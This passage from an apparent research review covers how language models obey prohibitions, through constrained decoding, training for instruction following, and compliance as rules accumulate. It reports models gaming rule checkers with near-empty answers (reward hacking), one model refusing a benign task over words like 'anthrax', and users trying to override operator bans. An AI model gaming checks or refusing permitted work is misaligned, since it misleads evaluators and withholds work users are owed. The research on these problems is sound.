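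Other fine-tuned models could replace a′. In the earlier FTPO example, stories averaged 20 banned patterns before training and two afterwards. If the patterns occurred at random, rejection sampling would need about 500 million drafts from the original model to get one clean story, and about seven from the trained model. Nobody has measured how far the accepted stories would be from g.

### Going back part of the way

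Approximately Aligned Decoding, or AprAD, needs no training. Melcer and colleagues compare it with masking and ASAp, which respond differently when the text breaks a rule. Masking, in effect, goes back one token. ASAp goes back to the beginning, but first removes the rejected text from the model's distribution so that it can't be drawn again. ASAp preserves the relative probabilities of permitted texts, but it is slow when there are very many ways to break the rule.

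AprAD goes back a variable distance:

1. The program removes the rejected text's probability, as ASAp does. This also lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it.
2. Starting from the first token, it keeps each token with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one, or always keeps it if the ratio is above 1.
3. At the first token it doesn't keep, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and the model continues from there.

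In the example with A and B, suppose the forbidden continuation is a single token. Once the model has written A and that token, removing the pair lowers A's probability from 0.9 to 0.08, so the program keeps A only 9% of the time and otherwise switches to B. Overall, 9.1% of outputs begin with A, compared with 8.3% under g and 90% with masking. The share is slightly higher than under g because the program always keeps A when the text happens to comply.

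The Antislop sampler never changes the words before a banned phrase. In the tapestry example, it always keeps "The art of", whereas AprAD could replace those words too.

Melcer and colleagues tested the methods on writing without a chosen vowel. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, 25 prompts such as "Describe elephants without using the letter 'E'" and allowed up to 200 tokens per answer. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for quality and from 1 to 3 for following the intent of the rule instead of dodging it.

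| Method | Quality | Intent | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The instruction alone never worked. With the mask, the model wrote "unches" for "inches", dropped letters from words and used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 model runs with only a word or two written, which explains its low scores.

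AprAD did much better, but the evidence is limited because each answer had only one rater and the four raters were AI researchers. A high score also didn't ensure a useful answer. For example, AprAD's instructions for tying a tie, written without the letter "O", mention a "bracelet end" and a fabric "shelf".

Banning a vowel is an extreme case because nearly every word could break the ban. When violations are rarer, AprAD needs little extra computation. In a test on Python programming tasks, a checker rejected code that used undefined names. On the 233 tasks where the methods gave different results, a model with 15 billion weights solved 21.4% without constraints, 22.1% with masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed 8% more model runs than unconstrained generation, and ASAp needed 56% more.

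Other methods also aim for the ideal distribution. *AdapTrack* (2025) is designed to preserve the relative probabilities of permitted outputs during constrained decoding. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds a chain of texts by proposing a new text at each step and accepting or rejecting it. Every text in the chain complies, and the distribution approaches g as the chain gets longer. Kim and colleagues tried an older method of this type and found that it converged very slowly.

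### Checking many patterns at once

All these methods need a way to detect forbidden text. A model tends to follow a smaller share of its instructions as their number grows, but a checker can enforce a thousand patterns as strictly as one. The difficulty is the amount of memory and time the checker needs.

For simple patterns, programmers often use a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each character. To ban "cat", it only has to track whether the text ends in "c", in "ca" or in neither. As *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) explains, the permitted next tokens depend only on the current state, so the program doesn't have to reread the text.

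A list of plain words is the easy case. The standard algorithm, Aho-Corasick, needs at most one state per character in the list, plus a starting state. A list of 8,000 15-character phrases would need at most about 120,000 states.

Patterns with a variable middle are harder. Suppose a writer bans "not only … but also", "on the one hand … on the other" and other two-part constructions, with any text allowed in between. After "not only", the automaton has to remember that "but also" is now forbidden. It also has to remember which of the other constructions have begun. A deterministic automaton is always in exactly one state, so it needs a separate state for every combination:

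| Two-part patterns | Combinations to remember |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion |

This growth doesn't affect every set of patterns. *Deterministic vs. Non Deterministic Finite Automata in Automata Processing* (2022) found that merging the patterns of one family of benchmarks into a single deterministic automaton caused exponential growth, but found no such growth for a synthetic benchmark.

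The alternative is to track the unfinished matches separately. *Treating Insomnia, Amnesia, and Acalculia in Regular Expression Matching* (2011) describes an automaton that can be in several states at once. For 30 two-part patterns, it would need to record only which of the 30 have begun, instead of having a separate state for each of the billion possible combinations. Programmers can also add or remove patterns without rebuilding the whole automaton, which suits an operator whose rules change between requests.

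This saves memory but takes more time per character, because the program must update every active state. Masking multiplies the work, since the program must check which of perhaps 262,000 tokens would complete a forbidden pattern. It is faster to draw one token, check it, and draw again from the same probabilities if it fails. This gives the same distribution as a mask, and redrawing doesn't require another run of the network. Redrawing becomes slow only when nearly all the probability is on forbidden tokens.

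The same approach works for secrets with a recognizable form. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes a program that keeps a rolling window of recent text and blocks tokens that would extend an email address, a social security number or a card number. The program detects these by their format, so it doesn't need the specific number in advance.

### The rule in the program and the rule in mind

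A guarantee covers only what the filter b can detect. A filter for card numbers written in digits doesn't stop a model from spelling them out in words, and a filter for the letter "I" permits the misspelling "unches". With a soft ban, even the exact string may appear.

Close copies cause the same problem when the aim is to stop a model from reproducing its training data. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting near-verbatim copies reveals significantly more reproduced text than counting only exact ones. A filter for exact passages would miss the near-verbatim copies.

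Sampling exactly from the ideal distribution g doesn't solve this either, because g keeps the model's relative probabilities among the permitted outputs, whatever the operator intended the rule to do. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 97% of the time, "the City of Light" 2% and "Lyon" 1%. If the operator bans the string "Paris", g gives "the City of Light" 67% and "Lyon" 33%, so the user gets either the forbidden answer in other words or a wrong answer.

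For GUARD and rejection sampling, b can be any program, including a classifier that judges the subject of a text. The method then guarantees only that the classifier accepted the output, which may still be a violation. If the classifier misses 2% of violations and never rejects a permitted text, and the model breaks the rule in 44% of drafts, 1.5% of the accepted texts are violations. If a hostile prompt raises the model's violation rate to 99.9%, about 95% of the accepted texts are violations, because the program keeps drawing drafts until the classifier accepts one. Refusing to answer after a set number of rejected drafts would reduce this risk.

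In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) directly seek a guarantee about subject matter for models with a narrow job, such as customer support, that hostile users try to lead onto other subjects. Domain certification is meant to provide a guarantee about how such a model behaves outside its intended domain, but somebody still has to define that domain in a form a program can use.

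## Training models to obey prohibitions they have not seen

FTPO and GUARD train a model to follow a rule chosen in advance, so each new rule requires more training. That doesn't suit a company that sells one model to many customers, because Nike's chatbot may have to avoid mentioning Adidas, and Adidas's chatbot the reverse. Developers can instead train a model to obey prohibitions in the prompt, including ones it did not see in training.

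### Two training aims

Training a model to produce certain text less often in every context can give the same violation rate as training it to obey prohibitions in the prompt. In the earlier toy example, "cat" had a 97% chance of coming next when its logit was 5.0, and an instruction that lowered the logit by 1.5 still left it at 90%. Training could reduce this to 30% by lowering the logit by 3 before the instruction is applied. It could also reach 30% by tripling the instruction's effect, so that it lowers the logit by 4.5. To tell which change occurred, researchers have to test the model without the instruction. "Cat" would then have a probability of 66% if training had lowered its logit, and 97% if training had only strengthened the instruction's effect.

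Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, shows that suppression everywhere can have drawbacks. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and no training prompt mentioned the ban. One version imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another received a reward for each ingredient it left out. Agarwal then asked the versions about 100 new dishes.

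| | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ingredient lists with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Lists of what a chef would use with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The models learned to avoid the words even when asked what other people cook with. The test can't show whether they had lost the knowledge or stopped expressing it. They were also poor at reporting the rule. When Agarwal asked which ingredients a chef would use but the model would avoid, the trained models named fewer than 0.2 of the five avoided ingredients on average.

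Agarwal tried to make the ban selective by rewarding the model for avoiding the banned ingredients in its own cooking and for including them when it described a chef's cooking. One reward discouraged the same words that the other encouraged, and the model ended up using the ingredients almost everywhere. The experiment used one small model with light fine-tuning, so a larger training run might succeed. A ban stated in the prompt gives the model a much clearer signal of when to avoid a word.

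### The Pink Elephant task

Castricato and colleagues trained models on such bans in 2024. They call the forbidden subject the Pink Elephant and the permitted alternative the Grey Elephant. They built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposed everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, and the researchers filtered both lists by hand.
2. StableBeluga2-70B, an open model, planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot's last reply brings up the forbidden subject.
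3. The same model criticized that reply and rewrote it without the subject.
4. A program discarded conversations where the subject appeared too early, was missing from the original reply or survived in the revision.

This produced 162,000 conversations. The researchers then used DPO with the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They call the method Direct Principle Feedback because it learns directly from the revisions, without the usual step of having people or a model rank several responses.

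No pair of subjects in the test set had appeared in training, though a single subject could recur in a different pair. For each test conversation, the model wrote a new final reply, with or without the ban.

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
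| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban did not work on either OpenHermes model. After training, it prevented about half of the prohibited mentions, which brought both models close to GPT-4. General ability barely changed. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation from 1 to 10, the smaller model rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger one fell from 6.28 to 6.09.

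More training of the same kind would probably not have removed the remaining mentions. One pass through the data raised the smaller model's success rate on validation conversations from 65.6% to 80.2%, and two more passes raised it only to 82.8%. Some of the remaining violations may be harmless, because the judge could count a polite refusal as a violation if it names the forbidden subject. The paper's own example of a good reply is such a refusal, which declines to answer questions about "American Universities".

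Each prompt in the test forbade one subject and offered an alternative. Castricato and colleagues left bans on whole categories, or on several subjects at once, to later work.

### Rewards that a program can calculate

Preference training needs a good reply for every bad one. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the model's own replies, which is easy when a program can check the rule. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took ordinary requests, appended rules such as "refrain from the use of !", and wrote a Python function to check each rule. The reward for a response is

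R = Σ_i v_i · m_i · w_i

where v_i is the result of the check on rule i, and the multiplier m_i and weight w_i let developers make some rules count more than others. If each v_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the other settings are all 1, the reward is the number of rules the response follows.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has three rules and four responses follow 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the scores are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best response more probable and the worst one less probable.

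The model learns nothing from a prompt if every response earns the same reward, so the method depends on the model complying at least occasionally. *VerIF* (2025) tested this on IFEval's checkable rules and found that two models' success rates rose by over 20% when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The models could already produce many compliant answers, and training could make those answers more likely.

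Pyatkin and colleagues got better results by training on prompts with up to five or six rules than by stopping at three, even though their test prompts contain no more than three. They kept a list of contradictory rules to avoid combining them in a prompt. Later training recipes are similar. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, uses two to six checkable rules per prompt.

### Transfer to new rules

IFEval has only 25 types of rule, and developers had trained on them so heavily that even small models scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore created IFBench, which combines 58 new types of rule with real users' requests in 300 prompts. They kept these rules out of training and wrote 29 other types to train on, along with IFEval's.

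Their main experiment used Tülu 3 8B, an open model from their own institute, Ai2.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types of rule used in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench (new types of rule) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench rules about words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench rules about sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench rules about format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench rules about counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |

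The model learned more than the training rules, though it still failed most of the new prompts. Even familiar rules did not transfer perfectly. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on those lower limits. Training on a wider range fixed this.

Reinforcement learning may not be essential for the transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO on the same prompts, using responses that passed every check as the chosen ones. GRPO scored much higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%), but their IFBench scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 prompts.

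IFBench provides little evidence about prohibitions. None of its rules gives the model a word or phrase to avoid. The closest are bans on whitespace, explanations, and country names in a list of capitals. The training rules include bans on full stops, exclamation marks, and a word from the user's request. That last ban is a good exercise in resisting priming, because the word appears in both the request and the rule. However, the paper doesn't report separate results for prohibitions.

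Commercial models have improved a great deal on IFBench since 2025, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking, is now 83.3%, by Grok 4.3. The scores don't follow general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than 59% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was about as capable overall. Ai2 repeats one explanation from Artificial Analysis, that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, which does little for the skill IFBench tests.

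### What the answers lose

A bad answer can also score well, because the checking program tests only whether the answer follows the rule. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request well, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". IFBench counts this as a success. Among the leading models tested, those that followed more rules tended to give worse answers.

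Training on the same check makes the problem worse. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu this way, its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One response to a mathematics problem just repeated the required keywords in bold.

Prohibitions are especially easy to satisfy by writing almost nothing. Yoon, Seo and colleagues asked for an explanation of a Python function that used no word more than five times. The original model explained the function properly within the limit, while the trained model answered only "config", which also obeys the rule. Agarwal guarded against this by giving no reward for recipes that were empty or too short.

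Yoon, Seo and colleagues explain the loss with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a rule c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + constant

The first term on the right measures how well the response satisfies the rule, and the second measures how likely the response would be given the request alone. Kim and colleagues' ideal distribution g has the same form. The checking program rewards only the first term. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token of responses under the original model, given only the request, fell from −1.50 to −5.91, so the typical token's probability dropped from 22% to 0.3%.

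Adding the missing term to the reward unchanged teaches the model to write long, repetitive text that is easy to predict. CALIF, proposed by Yoon, Seo and colleagues, sets limits by having the original model answer each request before training, once with the rule and once without it. The probabilities of these two answers, given the request alone, normally form the lower and upper ends of a range. During training, a response that follows at least one rule earns a small bonus if its probability falls within the range. A response above the range earns nothing.

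The averages over five models and settings were:

| | Rules satisfied on IFBench | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward from the checks only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF protected quality but lost more than half of the gain in obedience. Pyatkin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they added a reward for general quality. Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30%. Some of the gain on IFBench therefore seems to come from giving worse answers.

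The quality scores probably exaggerate the damage somewhat. The judge saw the request without the rule, so it could mark down a response for an oddity that the rule required. But on three other benchmarks, which cover both the rules and the content, models trained only on the checks beat the original models in just 14 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with CALIF did so in 40.

### Rules that a user tries to break

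A model may also have to obey an operator's ban while a user argues against it. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that bans in the prompt often failed when users told the model to disregard them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to keep obeying the operator in such cases. The operator's message sets a checkable rule, such as no emoji, no mention of competitors or no disclosure of a PIN. Another model writes user messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and a program scores the replies.

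Such training could teach a model to refuse whenever it sees a password. The researchers therefore included cases in which the operator says the password is not confidential, and counted refusals in those cases as failures.

The trained model did better on conflicts from outside the training set. In one internal test of conflicts between operator and user instructions, its share of correct responses rose from 84% to 95%. Its success rate against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its win rate in ordinary conversation against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

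Simple programs cannot check many bans, such as those on a subject or a tone. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 tasks with checklists written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as for a 235-billion-parameter model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench from a recipe that uses both programs and judge models.

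### A weaker prior or a stronger instruction

Rana argues that a prohibition competes with the model's learned prior. If so, Castricato and colleagues' training seems to have strengthened the prohibition without changing the prior. After training, mentions fell by half when the ban was present but stayed at 34% when it was absent.

This evidence has two weaknesses. All the models in the table, from OpenHermes-7B to GPT-4, mentioned the subject in 33% or 34% of replies without the ban. That rate probably depends mostly on how directly the user asks, so it might not reveal a modest change in the prior. The test pairs were also new, so training could have made the subjects in the training data rarer everywhere without affecting this result.

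A second check, on GPT-5-Mini, suggests that the model learned when to withhold a password instead of avoiding passwords in general. On a separate test in which the operator allowed it to reveal passwords, its score barely changed, from 91% before training to 90% after. The score should have dropped if training had simply made passwords less likely.

The variety of the training data may explain this. Agarwal's five ingredients were always forbidden, so the model could earn the reward just by suppressing those words. With thousands of different subjects, suppressing any one of them helps very little, and the model has to attend to the instruction to succeed across all of them.

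Including the ban in the training prompt probably also helps. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that when a training prompt asks for a trait, the model shows less of that trait later without the prompt. By the same logic, a model that practises avoidance under an explicit ban should be less likely to avoid the subject when there is no ban. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that other prompts could bring the trait back, especially if they put the model in an internal state similar to the one in training.

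Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion, but indirectly. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning on instructions, a model attended more to the words of the rule and less to irrelevant words. Attention alone is weak evidence, as Rana's correction showed. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) trained models to answer either from a text in the prompt or from their own knowledge, then used an intervention to show that a single direction in one layer controlled the choice. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without this training. Training on prohibitions may likewise make better use of a control that already exists, but the experiment did not involve prohibitions.

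Even when training strengthens an instruction, a model with a strong prior toward the banned text can still produce it. In the smaller OpenHermes model, the ban cut the odds of a mention by a factor of about 2.5 after training. If it had the same effect on a subject with a 97% chance of coming up, the chance would fall only to 93%. The effect may be much larger than this average on some prompts, and newer training may be more powerful. Repeating Rana's measurements on one model before and after training would show whether training can overcome a strong prior. If training only strengthens the instruction, P0 will stay the same and P1 will fall, and the words with a P0 near 1 will show whether P1 falls far enough.

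## Many rules at once and over long conversations

A company's chatbot usually has several rules to follow. Its system prompt may forbid five subjects, require a disclaimer and limit the length of replies. Breaking any one of these rules can make a reply unusable, so the operator cares most about joint compliance, the share of outputs that obey every rule. Training on prompts with several rules helps.

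### Ten rules at 95% each

Suppose a model follows each of ten rules in 95% of its outputs. If the failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of outputs (0.95^10). That share would be 95% if all ten rules always failed together, and 50% if no two ever failed in the same output. With independent failures, following all ten rules in 95% of outputs would require a success rate of about 99.5% for each rule.

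The estimate also assumes that adding rules doesn't make the existing ones harder to follow. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested both assumptions by adding between one and ten compatible rules to the same 216 writing tasks. When they multiplied the success rates for each rule alone, their estimate of how often models would follow all ten rules was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they multiplied the success rates for each rule in ten-rule prompts, the error was only 2 points. The failures were therefore close to independent, but a rule's success rate depended on how many other rules were in the prompt.

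In a second test, on Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within a maximum length in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, and in 2% when there were five other rules. One of those five required a licence notice, whose long lines may account for part of the drop.

The measurements depend on having programs check the answers. When answers had to follow five rules, programs found that 57% obeyed all of them, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, passed 82%.

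### Which rules fail as others are added

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 newer models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. The average success rate per rule closely followed a simple formula, where k is the number of rules:

success rate per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added rule lowers the compliance rate for every rule to about 92% of its previous value, and the rate of obeying all the rules together falls much faster. That joint rate dropped below half at seven rules for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

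With eight rules, the models followed each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, the rate for all eight would seem to be only 0.41^8, or 0.08%. Most of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. If a third of the models followed each rule 80% of the time and the rest 21%, the average would be 41%, and with independent failures the models would follow all eight rules 5.6% of the time.

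Vasileva also measured how strongly rule failures were correlated within each model, on a scale where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the rules always fail together. The correlation averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of rules. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as two rules that both fail when the number of sentences is wrong.

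Bans on words and digits held up better than most other rules:

| Rule | Success rate as the only rule | Average success rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Leave out a given letter | 47% | 51% |

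Vasileva's explanation is that some rules require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer, such as a running count, while others need only a single decision. The models often came close on the counting rules, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50, which suggests that they understood the rule but couldn't follow it exactly.

Asking a model to plan its answer first made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise the answer raised joint compliance by 11.5 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 in GPT-5.5 and not at all in Claude Opus 4.7.

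Giving three other models five attempts at each prompt helped more, with gains of up to 22 to 24 points. If the attempts were independent, a model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would succeed within five attempts 87% of the time, a gain of more than 50 points. The actual gains were much smaller, so when one attempt at a prompt fails, the others tend to fail too. Rejection sampling would be slow on prompts where this happens.

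### Hundreds of required words

Models can follow far more rules when each rule only requires them to include a word. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given words. Of the 20 models tested, the best included 68% of the words when there were 500. Distyl AI's page on the benchmark also reports that models are more likely to follow instructions that come early in the list.

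Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, reran that test on newer models in May 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports perfect scores at 500 words, and Arize had to extend the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find the new limits. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750.

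Some failures at this scale were mostly unrelated to losing track of the list. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the task because the list contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up its whole output allowance on reasoning and write almost no report.

GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report but often breaks one of seven mixed rules. This is partly because IFScale measures the share of required words included. A report with 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50 of them, so its joint compliance is zero. IFScale's rules also interfere with each other less, since adding one word rarely stops the model from adding another, whereas adding a sentence can break a sentence count, a word count and a rule about sentence lengths.

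A model's success at including required words is poor evidence that it can avoid forbidden ones. Research on contextual entrainment found that naming a word in the prompt makes a model more likely to write it. This helps the model include required words but makes forbidden ones harder to avoid.

### Formatting rules alongside another task

A model may also fail to follow a rule because the prompt includes another task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added an unrelated task to the end of 90 prompts that each contained a formatting or wording rule, with six prompts for each of 15 rule types. The task could be a trivia question, a mathematics problem or an article to summarize.

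Without it, three models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers. The extra task lowered compliance by between 1 and 21 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost the most. With one mathematics problem added, compliance changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
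| Write an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write only in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Leave out given words | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Keep to a word limit | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Each figure comes from six prompts, each run three times, so one answer changes it by about 6 points. Even so, the bans clearly did better than the rules at the top of the table. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every token, while a closing phrase comes only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else.

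The forbidden words may have been unlikely to appear anyway, because they belonged to the original writing task and are seldom needed to solve an arithmetic problem. Mittal didn't measure how often they appeared without the ban. The result for commas is more informative because commas are common in almost any prose.

Many of the failures may have occurred because it was unclear which part of the answer the rule covered. One prompt required a text ending with "Peace!" and no words after it, but also included a request for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended a rap with "Peace!" and put the summary below it, which counted as a violation. Mittal inspected 187 failures in which the model had done the added task correctly. In 169 of them, the model applied the rule to one part of the answer but not to another.

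### What a reminder does

A different prompt format raised compliance to 90–100% for all three models. It stated the rule first, under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ended by reminding the model of it. The improvement can't be credited to the reminder alone, because the new format also dropped the original writing task. That left only one task, so it was clearer what the rule covered, and the answers were often much shorter.

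Mittal's second experiment better isolated the effect of the reminder by adding it to prompts that were otherwise built the same way, with up to five rules each. The reminder raised joint compliance by an average of 5.8 points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. In one condition it lowered o4-mini's compliance by 20 points, though each condition had only ten prompts.

This experiment also shows how joint compliance falls as rules accumulate:

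| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 92.5% | 80.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |

For o4-mini, the independence estimate is far too high if it starts from the 99% success rate on a single rule, since 0.99^5 is 95%. Across all these prompts, though, the model's success rates for the 11 rule types averaged 86%, and 0.86^5 is 47%, almost exactly the observed figure. All three models again followed the bans reliably, obeying the ban on commas every time and the ban on given words at least 99% of the time.

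Rules can also make a model less accurate at its task. Mittal reports that a formatting rule cut o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 27% on sets of three mathematics problems, but the comparison is uneven. The 93% is an average over single questions from three benchmarks, not the model's accuracy on sets of three without a rule. Accuracy with a rule was also higher, at 54%, on sets of five problems, which should be harder. The rule may well have lowered accuracy, but how much is uncertain.

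### When enforcing one rule blocks another

Some of Vasileva's prompts contained contradictory rules, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, the models used the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a rule about the sum of the numbers in the text, they followed the ban 91% of the time and never got the sum right. In both cases, the models followed the easier rule more often.

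Two rules that are compatible in principle can also conflict because of how a program enforces them. The mask that enforces one rule may remove tokens needed to follow another. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found such a conflict in a business assistant that had to search the web and then answer in JSON, a format with named fields that other programs can read.

To search, the model writes a tool call, which is specially marked text that the surrounding software detects and carries out. Six open models made tool calls in every trial without a JSON rule and in no trials with it. The models also produced JSON reliably when they had no tools. Joint compliance was zero, although multiplying the two success rates would have predicted 80% to 100%.

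Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software that runs the models. The software turned the required JSON fields into a finite automaton and masked every token that could not continue a valid answer. Qwen models start a tool call with a marker that opens with an angle bracket. A JSON answer has to start with a brace, so the mask blocked the marker and the model could not begin a call.

This explains why stronger instructions didn't help. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because it changes the logits and the mask then overrides them. An API setting that makes tool calls mandatory also made no difference. The failure was easy to miss because the answers were valid JSON. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, filled a field with invented search results.

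GPT-5.4-mini made its tool calls with or without the JSON rule, perhaps because OpenAI enforces the format differently. Li and colleagues saw the same failure in two serving programs and concluded that the models were partly responsible. But both programs used the same engine to build the mask, so the comparison doesn't support that conclusion.

Running the model twice solved the problem. In the first run, the model could call tools and had no required format. In the second, it received the search results and wrote the JSON without access to tools. Both success rates were then 100%, but this method required an extra run and more tokens. The masks in the Taboo experiment caused a similar but milder conflict when a ban on one phrase also blocked the ordinary words "per" and "la".

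### Eight rules over 25 turns

A model can also stop following a rule even when the set of rules stays the same. Gamage tested this in 4,416 trials using debugging conversations. The model read a policy file containing eight rules at turn 2, then had to write a long incident report at a turn between 5 and 25. A program checked the report against all eight rules.

The fall from 73% to 33% in Mistral Large 3 concerned only one of the eight rules. These are the model's figures in conversations without added tool descriptions:

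| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use numbered lists only, never bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use markdown headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
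| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The requirements held almost perfectly, but so did three of the five bans. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four of the 12 models, and the other three fit the contrast between prohibitions and requirements less well. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron's compliance with the ban dropped and then partly recovered, and Gemma 4 kept every rule in these conversations.

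Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of text, but its content mattered as well. The two models tested with a further control broke more rules with descriptions of cloud software than with neutral descriptions of similar length. Neither model was among the four with results for individual rules, so this finding can't explain why the ban on bullet points failed in Mistral.

Gamage also states that repeating the rules before compliance drops too far restores it. None of the three experimental conditions repeated the rules, so there are no figures for how well this works or how long the effect lasts. The recommended intervals, at most 7 turns for Qwen and 10 for Mistral, come from the points at which compliance fell below 50%. An operator who needs compliance above 50% would have to repeat the rules sooner.

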